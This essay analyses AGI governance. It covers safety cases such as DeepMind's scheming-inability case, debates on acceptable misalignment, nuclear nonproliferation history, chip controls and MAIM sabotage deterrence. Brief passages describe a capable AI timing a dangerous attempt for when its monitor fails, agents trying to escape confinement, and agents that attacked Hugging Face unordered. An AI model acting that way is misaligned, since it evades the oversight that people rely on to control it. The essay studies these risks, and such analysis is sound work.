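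The reactor engineers' method of multiplying the chances of separate failures works only if those failures are independent. A tsunami is no more likely when the generators are out of order, but a capable AI might wait to attempt something dangerous until it knew that its monitor was failing. Developers therefore may not be able to calculate the risk by multiplying the chance that a model makes such an attempt by the chance that its monitor misses it.

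### What AI safety cases lack

Google DeepMind has published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argues that a misaligned AI could cause severe harm only if it both understood its own situation well and had the stealth of a top human expert, and that tests show Gemini doesn't have both abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers, who each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. They praise DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly, but they think important parts of it are missing.

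DeepMind did not define "severe harm", say whether the case covered only the model or also its tools and safeguards, or explain who would use the model. "Internal deployment" might mean use by a few researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide anything. They also wanted DeepMind to state what would make the case invalid, because developers are working to give models a better understanding of their situation, which makes them more useful.

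The reviewers also dispute DeepMind's claim that severe harm requires expert stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither case involved concealment. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample, but Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. DeepMind's claim might still hold for the disaster the critics fear most, since neither accident came close to threatening humanity.

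Feakins and colleagues object to how AI researchers use safety cases in general. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices from the first design onwards, not because it passed its test flights. AI researchers usually begin a safety case once the model exists, and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues would start before training, with decisions such as what to leave out of the training data, and keep updating the case until the developer retires the model. The case would then depend less on tests that a model might recognise, but it would still depend on them to some extent, because nobody yet knows which choices in training reliably produce the intended goals.

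Safety research gets little independent checking. Navaie looked at ten alignment papers, and none cited a replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. The sample is tiny and only one person coded it, but if such checks were common, at least one of the papers would probably have cited one.

A good document also doesn't help if the person approving the system doesn't understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that time pressure and AI-written paperwork make this more likely. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the case, predict the effects of changes, and challenge the argument, and that they list what they don't understand. They devised such tests for an imaginary robot company but haven't tried them on anyone. If the tests worked, they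 could reveal that nobody at a company understood its most advanced system well enough to approve it.

### When the remaining misalignment is acceptable

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, start from the view that nobody will ever align a system perfectly. They are writing about robots that keep learning after they leave the factory, and they compare them to a playground. Children will fall however well somebody designs it, so the designer limits the height of the climbing frame and puts soft ground underneath.

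Van Lier and colleagues think the remaining risk is acceptable only if it meets three conditions. There must be credible limits on the harm, including on how many people it could affect and whether it could be irreversible. The decision to accept the risk must be justified publicly, taking into account who bears the risk and who had the power to agree to it. And people must be able to revise the decision when they learn something new. To keep revision possible, van Lier and colleagues would introduce robots in stages and stop if the risks could no longer be limited or justified.

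These conditions are sensible for a household robot, which has a limited reach and an off switch, but they are much harder to meet for a superintelligence. Van Lier and colleagues say that a low probability doesn't make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable, and nobody could revise a decision after permanently losing control. The focus on acceptable risk therefore doesn't automatically favour building AGI. Supporters of building it would have to show both that a failure was unlikely and that it could be contained.

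### Whether safety measures could make the outcome worse

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that making AI safer may be dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so if she gets it, she will probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

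Their argument about AI has the same structure. AI will fail at some point, where a failure is something like an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse, so they shouldn't make AI safer. The three philosophers offer this as a puzzle, and they exempt measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, because these don't lead to more dangerous instruments.

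An optimist can argue that failure isn't certain if safety improves faster than the danger grows. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, that preventing harm takes much more precision than causing it, and that the danger only has to outpace safety once. Their first point is a good one, since human error may keep the yearly risk from ever falling below some minimum. But if the risk stayed at a minimum of one in a million, there would be an even chance of avoiding failure for almost 700,000 years. A delay that long would be worth a great deal, even if the eventual failure was worse than an earlier one would have been.

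Others accept that AI will fail and want to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. The philosophers reply that such measures could also make the timing of a failure less predictable, which is bad if the damage grows quickly with time. Suppose it grows with the square of the number of years, so that a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, the expected damage is 125 units, even though the average date is still year 10. This is correct, but it is a reason to check how each measure affects the timing rather than to reject all of them. The philosophers also concede that handles fixed to the rock might be a great idea, because the climber could grab them as she fell. A DNA synthesiser that refuses to make dangerous sequences is like a handle, since it reduces the harm that AI can do at any level of power.

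A third reply is to look beyond the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack bigger, but it is obviously still right to save it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne respond that AI is different because nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen, and an early one might prompt people to prevent them. They add that if AI seems safe, it will attract more money, which could bring the final disaster forward.

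Safety work can speed up AI development. Training models on people's preferences made them better behaved, but also much easier to sell. Still, withholding safety measures helps only if a small disaster would stop companies from building more powerful models. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 killed nobody, so it doesn't count as a failure in the philosophers' sense, but it was a very public warning, and companies went on building more powerful models. If they would also carry on after 10,000 deaths, withholding safety measures would add an early disaster without preventing the later one.

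The argument also compares only two options, giving the climber chalk and refusing it. If she is certain to fall, it would be better to talk her down while she is still four feet up. The philosophers mention bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their view.

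## How nuclear proliferation was limited, and how far it was

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them then, and nine have them in 2026. Critics of AGI cite this record as evidence that governments can hold back a dangerous technology. The strength of that evidence depends on what kept the number down and what the controls failed to prevent.

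### The scarce ingredient

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The principles of a simple bomb have been public for decades, but the material is very hard to make. About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and only about 1% heavier. An enrichment plant separates them by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges, each raising the concentration of uranium-235 slightly. Most power reactors use fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, and bombs typically use about 90%.

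Natural uranium has about 138 unwanted atoms for each atom of uranium-235, and reactor fuel enriched to 4% has 24. A plant that makes reactor fuel has already removed more than 80% of the unwanted atoms, and the same machines can remove most of the rest. This is why a country's neighbours may worry about an enrichment plant even if its stated purpose is electricity.

The other route is to run a reactor, which turns some of its uranium-238 into plutonium, and then extract the plutonium chemically from the used fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, assumes a state could make a bomb with about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or with highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

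Both routes to a bomb, producing plutonium in a reactor and enriching uranium, require large installations and unusual equipment. Satellites can often spot a reactor by its cooling system. Centrifuge plants are easier to hide, but they need special metals, pumps and electronics that few companies make. Inspectors who get inside can wipe surfaces with a cloth and test the microscopic particles it picks up to learn how far the plant has enriched its uranium.

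### Inspections, bargains and threats

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a weapon before 1967. The other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to pursue disarmament.

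Verification, which means checking that members keep their promises, works much like an audit. Each member state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and check that all material entering a plant either leaves it or is still there. They can't physically stop a government from taking the material, but they hope to notice early enough for other countries to react.

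Inspections are weakest at sites that a state has not declared. Iraq ran a large secret enrichment programme in the 1980s, and inspectors discovered it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, but states can decline to sign it.

Suppliers also restrict what they sell. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful research. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on lists of sensitive goods and on conditions for selling them.

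Some states have less reason to want a bomb because an ally protects them. The United States has promised to defend Germany, Japan and South Korea, if necessary with nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the United States keeps 100 to 120 nuclear bombs at air bases in five or six other NATO countries. *Disarmament by Replacement* (Williams, 2026) points out that this protection makes disarmament harder. If the United States gave up its weapons, its allies might leave the NPT and build their own, but if it keeps them, other members may lose faith in the treaty.

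A state that cheats may face sanctions or an attack. The IAEA can report it to the United Nations Security Council, but any of the council's five permanent members can veto sanctions, and these are the five states that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Syria is not known to have tried again, but Iraq responded by secretly expanding its effort, which led to the programme that inspectors missed.

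### Secrecy before the bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard made the earliest attempt at control. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew which element could sustain one, and later assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom by bombarding it with neutrons. A chain reaction might be possible if each split released at least two new neutrons, so Szilard urged physicists in America and Europe not to publish their measurements of that number.

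Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but the plan failed because one group, Frédéric Joliot's in Paris, wouldn't cooperate. It published its result in the spring of 1939, and the Americans then published theirs. Within weeks German scientists had told their government that a bomb might be possible.

Secrecy worked better after the war began. From 1940, American physicists held back their papers on fission, and Szilard persuaded Fermi not to reveal that very pure graphite was suitable for a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, rejected it and chose heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much difference this made, because the German project was short of resources anyway. The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that papers on fission had disappeared from American journals, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin.

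After Hiroshima everyone knew that a bomb was possible. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the basic science was already public and that the real obstacles were expertise, industry and money. Many Americans nevertheless believed there was an "atomic secret" that they could keep from the Soviet Union. The American government published a semi-technical account of the project in August 1945, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. Two senior American science officials had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

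### International ownership and the Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a group of consultants that included Robert Oppenheimer produced a far more ambitious plan for the American government, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan after the two officials who led the committee. The consultants thought inspections would never be enough as long as nations ran their own enrichment plants. They wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could produce material for bombs. Nations could still run power reactors under licence. International ownership would have made cheating much easier to recognise, because any enrichment plant run by a nation would have been a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

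The authority would have spread its plants across many countries, so if the arrangement broke down and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would have had a great advantage. But the plan relied partly on "denaturing", a treatment meant to make reactor fuel useless for bombs, which turned out not to work. It also didn't say when the United States would stop making bombs or what would happen to the ones it already had.

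Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as the US representative, presented a tougher version in June 1946. He wanted swift punishment that no Security Council veto could block, and he left mining to private companies. His plan called for an early survey of Soviet uranium, but the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with all bombs destroyed within three months. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. That December, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

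Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the Baruch Plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. Any agreement had to be carried out in stages, and whichever side gave something up first took a risk. The commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both immediately.

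Inspection created a similar difficulty. Inspectors with enough freedom to rule out a secret Soviet bomb project could also have located Soviet nuclear sites for American bombers. This worry was plausible, since several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe think the United States held back partly because the public was tired of war and partly because the country wasn't ready. At the end of 1947 it had 13 bombs and didn't know where many of the targets were.

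Neither government wanted control badly enough to accept these risks. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing firm conclusions from one episode, especially as the Soviet side is less well documented. They also find it remarkable that a country with a monopoly on such a weapon seriously discussed giving it up.

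### Nine states instead of twenty-five

The NPT was more modest than the plan Oppenheimer's group had wanted, because it left dangerous plants under national control and relied on inspectors. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the nine nuclear states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, including retired ones awaiting dismantling.

| State | First test | Warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 5,042 |
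| Russia (Soviet Union until 1991) | 1949 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 620 |
| India | 1974 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 |
| Israel | None confirmed | 90 |

Five states tested a nuclear weapon between 1945 and 1964. Only three more have done so in the 62 years since, though Israel probably built its first weapons in the late 1960s. No state is known to have joined them since 2006, although the technology is more widely understood than it was in Kennedy's day.

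About 30 states have at least considered getting nuclear weapons, and most stopped early. Sweden had an advanced programme but gave it up in the 1960s because of its cost and opposition at home. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under pressure from the United States, which they depended on for defence. Argentina and Brazil ended their secret nuclear efforts as military rule gave way to civilian government, and in 1991 they agreed to inspect each other. Libya abandoned its programme in 2003 after years of sanctions.

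South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and given them all up. It built six bombs, then dismantled them around 1990. By then the bombs had lost most of their purpose, because the Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and the white government was preparing to give up power. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk announced in 1993 that the bombs had existed, and IAEA inspectors checked the production records against the remaining uranium.

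Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus also gave up nuclear weapons, sending the warheads they had inherited from the Soviet Union to Russia by 1996. Moscow had controlled the launch codes. In return, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect the three countries' borders. Russia seized part of Ukraine in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, who had given up his nuclear weapons programme, was overthrown in 2011 by rebels with NATO air support. Both cases make it harder to persuade another government that it would be safe without nuclear weapons.

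### Where the controls failed

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but in 1992 inspectors found signs that it had extracted more plutonium than it admitted. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. Sanctions have not made it disarm. Kristensen and Korda think it may have enough fissile material for at least 90 warheads.

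Any member can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, so a government can build a nuclear industry legally and then leave when it is close to a bomb. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined.

Export controls failed badly in the case of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the 1970s for a Dutch company involved in centrifuge research. He took designs and the names of suppliers back to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for its bombs. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and gave Libya drawings of a bomb. It got round the controls by buying parts separately and having some made in countries with weak rules, such as Malaysia. Intelligence agencies eventually infiltrated the network, and in 2003 the authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya never came close to a bomb,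 because it had drawings and crates of equipment but few people who could make a centrifuge plant work.

The treaty also did little to restrain the states that already had weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe put the number of bombs at fewer than 20 in 1947 and more than 10,000 in 1959. The world total peaked at about 70,000 in 1986, sixteen years after the nuclear powers' promise to pursue disarmament took effect. It has since fallen by more than 80%, mainly because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow agreed to cuts.

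Arsenals that large came close to causing disasters by accident. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to explode. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1979 a training program run by mistake on the American warning system showed a massive Soviet attack. In 1983 sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to signal the launch of five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm without being sure it was one.

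It is hard to know how close any of these came to nuclear war. Petrov, for example, couldn't have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too. But all four happened in the two countries with the most experience handling nuclear weapons, so stopping proliferation would not have prevented them. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are still on high alert, almost all of them American or Russian.

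### The system in 2026

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the first time three conferences in a row had failed (Elbahtimy 2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*). Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, describe a different quarrel each time. In 2015 it was over a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 over a Ukrainian nuclear power station under Russian occupation. In 2026 the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never have nuclear weapons, while Iran objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

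The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The failure has little legal effect, since the treaty's obligations continue whether or not a conference reaches agreement. But the negotiations showed how little the nuclear powers were willing to promise. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that the final draft omitted earlier language on the urgency of disarmament, on not using nuclear weapons first and on a halt to producing fissile material. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons had expired in February with no replacement. The number of warheads available for use rose by about 130 in the year to January 2026, though the total fell as old ones were dismantled.

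Iran is the most urgent test of the inspections. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites and destroyed or badly damaged its three known working enrichment plants. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since, and that nobody outside Iran can account for its highly enriched uranium. The last estimate, from the day the bombing began, was 440.9 kilograms, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The uranium was enriched to as much as 60%, and could be enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's rule of thumb if Iran enriched it further.

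Inspectors had planned to visit another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on the day the attack started. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The bombing probably set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but it also left inspectors knowing much less. In November 2026 Iranian members of parliament were debating whether to leave the NPT, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

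Other countries without nuclear weapons are relying more on their allies' arsenals. Tytti Erasto, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, told DW that nuclear policy in Finland and Sweden, which have long supported disarmament, has changed drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine and they joined NATO. Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact with Pakistan in September 2025. Pakistan's defence minister suggested that its nuclear capabilities would be available to the Saudis, but also reportedly said nuclear weapons were "not on the radar".

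### How much the controls achieved

Controls explain only part of the gap between the 25 nuclear states Kennedy warned of and today's nine. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, which gave him a reason to stress the danger, and some of the countries he had in mind might never have built a bomb even without controls. But South Korea and Taiwan stopped their weapons programs under pressure from an ally, and Libya did so after sanctions and the seizure of its centrifuge parts. It is hard to believe that all three would have stopped without that pressure. Controls worked best on governments that had not yet built a weapon and needed something from the countries applying the controls.

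Nonproliferation measures didn't stop the first countries that built the bomb. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had it before the IAEA existed, and France and China had it before the NPT. Pakistan and North Korea later showed that even a poor country can succeed if its government is willing to accept the sacrifices. Williams observes that states have often given up weapons they no longer needed but almost never weapons they still valued. South Africa's bombs had lost most of their value by the time it dismantled them. The United States and Russia have cut their arsenals steeply since the Cold War, but China is expanding its own, and no major power has given up its weapons entirely.

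## Where AI resembles nuclear weapons and where it does not

Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons largely by controlling fissile material. Critics of AGI hope that controlling advanced chips would work similarly. That depends partly on the chips and partly on the other properties in this table.

| Property | Nuclear weapons | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, at least for frontier models |
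| Visibility | Reactors are easy to spot, enrichment plants less so | Large data centres are easy to spot, but not what they are computing |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own fissile material | A finished model is a file |
| Civilian value | Electricity, which doesn't require a bomb | Very large, and it grows with capability |
| Ownership | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Clarity of the danger | Obvious since Hiroshima | Experts disagree |
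| Does harm need a decision? | Almost always | No |

### Chips as the scarce ingredient

Each step in making an AI chip depends on very few companies. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC manufactures them, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. Nearly all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A government that controls any of these steps can delay everyone who relies on that step.

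The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and the Dutch government doesn't let ASML sell its most advanced machines there. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). The research group Epoch AI expects China's memory shortage to ease by 2028 as domestic production grows. But Huawei will still have to use older manufacturing processes, so Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine times.

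The gap is also visible in the data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

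Chips are scarce, and controls on them have had an effect. But they differ from uranium in several ways, most importantly that people can use chips without possessing them. A company in Shanghai can train a model on chips in Malaysia, but nobody can build a bomb from plutonium held in another country. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that China's remote access to foreign data centres is equivalent to about a million H100s this year and could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Chinese companies have also used smuggled chips and trained their models on the outputs of American ones. Parekh's *AI* (2026) describes moves by Washington and American AI companies in November to block all three routes.

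A government can also undo its own controls. If the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The United States may have reasons to sell, because China can also withhold supplies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* cites the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that the US had to resume Nvidia's sales to China to get Beijing to restart shipments of crucial materials.

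The amount of uranium needed for a bomb also stays roughly the same, while the compute needed for a given level of AI falls as researchers find better methods. If it halved every year, a developer would need less than a thousandth as much after ten years. A limit on chips would therefore have to get stricter over time to keep preventing the same level of AI. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel thinks his own system, Hyperon, could reach AGI on networks of ordinary computers, which would leave "no obvious chokepoint to govern". Nobody has done this yet, and the leading models still come from companies with very large data centres.

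### What outsiders can see, and what thieves can take

Large data centres are at least as conspicuous as reactors. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to track each building at the site, starting with the clearing of the land in October 2023. Cottier and Bye estimated the site's power from the type, size and number of its cooling units. They took signs such as moving fans and water vapour above a cooling tower as evidence that buildings were operating.

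This gives a good idea of where the chips are but only a rough idea of how many there are. The 90% confidence interval for the number runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, a factor of almost four. You also can't tell from a moving fan whether the chips below it are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors of AI have no equivalent of the swabs that show how far a plant has enriched its uranium, so they would need access to the chips or the company's records.

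Progress in AI also depends on ideas, which satellites cannot detect. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek had built it with much less money and infrastructure than comparable American models required, partly by using better algorithms.

Theft is also a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear weapons. Libya never got close to a bomb with the drawings and parts it bought from Khan's network, but a thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished product without paying for the training compute, and needs only enough chips to run it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Open-weight models can be downloaded without any theft.

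### Why more people want to build it

Goertzel's main objection to the nuclear comparison is that nuclear weapons don't have the "transformative positive economic and human value" that drives the spread of AI. With a pause, he points out, a rich country with the strongest army would be asking poorer ones to give up something that was making them better off.

This undermines the kind of bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries get civilian nuclear technology in return for giving up the bomb. Governments could offer access to safer, narrower AI in return for not building AGI. But much of AGI's expected value comes from its ability to do almost any job, which is also what makes it dangerous, so the offer would be less attractive.

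Companies also stand to lose more money from a ban on AGI than they did from limits on nuclear weapons. In 1946 Congress made the American government the sole owner of the country's fissile material, so no company stood to make a fortune by selling bombs. AI companies have investors who expect a return, and they can lobby against a ban. But governments have more ways to influence a company than to influence a rival's weapons programme, because they can license the company, tax it, or make it pay for the harm it causes.

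### Jet engines, bombs and the clarity of the danger

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest award, with Yoshua Bengio, rejects the nuclear comparison. He has instead likened banning AGI to banning jet engines in 1920, when nobody had built one and so nobody could have said how to make it safe. A ban would have prevented a technology that now carries billions of passengers a year.

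LeCun's comparison with jet aircraft is a good warning against regulating a machine whose design nobody knows, but it was stronger when AGI seemed decades away. The first jet flew in 1939, 19 years after his imaginary ban, whereas AI agents can already do a skilled person's work for a day or more at a time. Jets became safe because engineers could study crashes. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly pressurised it until it failed, which showed that metal fatigue was to blame. The comparison doesn't rebut the critics' second premise, because it depends on AI failing in ways people can survive.

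Yudkowsky thinks the nuclear comparison makes AI look too safe. He once posted a list of reasons why AGI is the more serious danger. He says that a bomb can't copy or improve itself, and that scientists understand how bombs work and can calculate how powerful one will be before they set it off. He thinks even a full nuclear exchange would not kill everyone. He also says that making one nuclear weapon doesn't let its owner immediately deploy 100,000 more, and that there aren't dozens of venture-backed companies trying to build bigger ones.

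Some items on Yudkowsky's list are weaker than others. He says that the materials and factories for nuclear weapons are relatively easy to spot, but so are today's largest AI data centres. He also complains that politicians take nuclear weapons seriously but not AI, which has been less true since legislators introduced bills to ban superintelligence. His points about understanding and prediction have held up better. Weapons scientists got the yield of the Castle Bravo test wrong, but they did know how to calculate yields. There is no comparable way to calculate what an AI model will be able to do, or what it will try to do, before training it.

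### A bomb has no aims of its own

In nuclear deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because the other could retaliate. Both can keep their weapons for decades because a warhead does nothing until somebody launches it, though a false alarm could lead people to launch by mistake. An AI agent might look for ways to escape its confinement. Nobody ordered the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 to do so. If a superintelligence were hard to control, having one would be dangerous in itself, and the danger would be greater if two rivals each had one.

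This removes the basis for a stable standoff, but it also gives governments a selfish reason not to build. Suppose two governments each decide whether to build a superintelligence. Each scores dominating the other as 1, being dominated as −1, and a loss of control, which destroys both, as −10. Each scores the outcome as 0 if neither builds, or if both build and keep control.

If the technology never escapes control, each government does better by building, whatever the other does. It scores 1 instead of 0 if its rival holds back, and 0 instead of −1 if its rival builds. This is the logic of an arms race. But if a project has a 20% chance of losing control, a government that builds alone can expect

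$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-10) = -1.2,$$

which is worse than the 0 it would get if both held back. If the rival is going to build anyway, staying out scores −2.8. Joining in scores −2 if a second project adds no risk, so the government should join. If the second project has its own independent 20% chance of disaster, the combined risk is 36% and joining scores −3.6, so it should stay out even then.

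*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) concludes that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the example, that conclusion depends on how likely each government thinks it is that control would be lost. A government that put the chance below one in eleven would still want to build if its rival held back. Expert disagreement about the danger could therefore decide whether there is a race.

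### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence for AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, rivals would threaten to sabotage any project that was about to produce a superintelligence.

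In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a country with the only superintelligence might develop weapons that defeated its rivals' nuclear forces, and that no promise to use the superintelligence peacefully would reassure those rivals. The rivals would also be in danger if the country lost control of it. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that frontier AI is easy to disrupt, because it needs huge data centres that are hard to bury, its supply chain is fragile, and most companies have poor security. A rival could begin with spying and covert interference, move to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks and Khoja expect each country, knowing this, to avoid the riskiest step, which they take to be handing AI research over entirely to AI.

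*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions precedents from nuclear history: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These are only mildly encouraging, because North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway and Iran kept enriching uranium.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work. They think AI fails four: a clear red line, visible attacks, certainty about who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether the ability to retaliate would survive a first strike, whether retaliation would succeed, and whether the weapons would stay under control. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that several of these conditions are irrelevant, because MAIM relies on stopping a project in advance rather than retaliating afterwards. A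 country can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't solve the problems with red lines or visibility, since a country has to know when to act.

The automation of AI research is a blurry red line. Suppose AI does 95% of a company's research and people only approve the experiments. It isn't obvious whether a rival should attack then, wait until 99%, or should have attacked already. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. American generals have suggested they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat. But unlike an attacker taking down a power grid, an AI company could cross the line in small steps that each looked like ordinary business.

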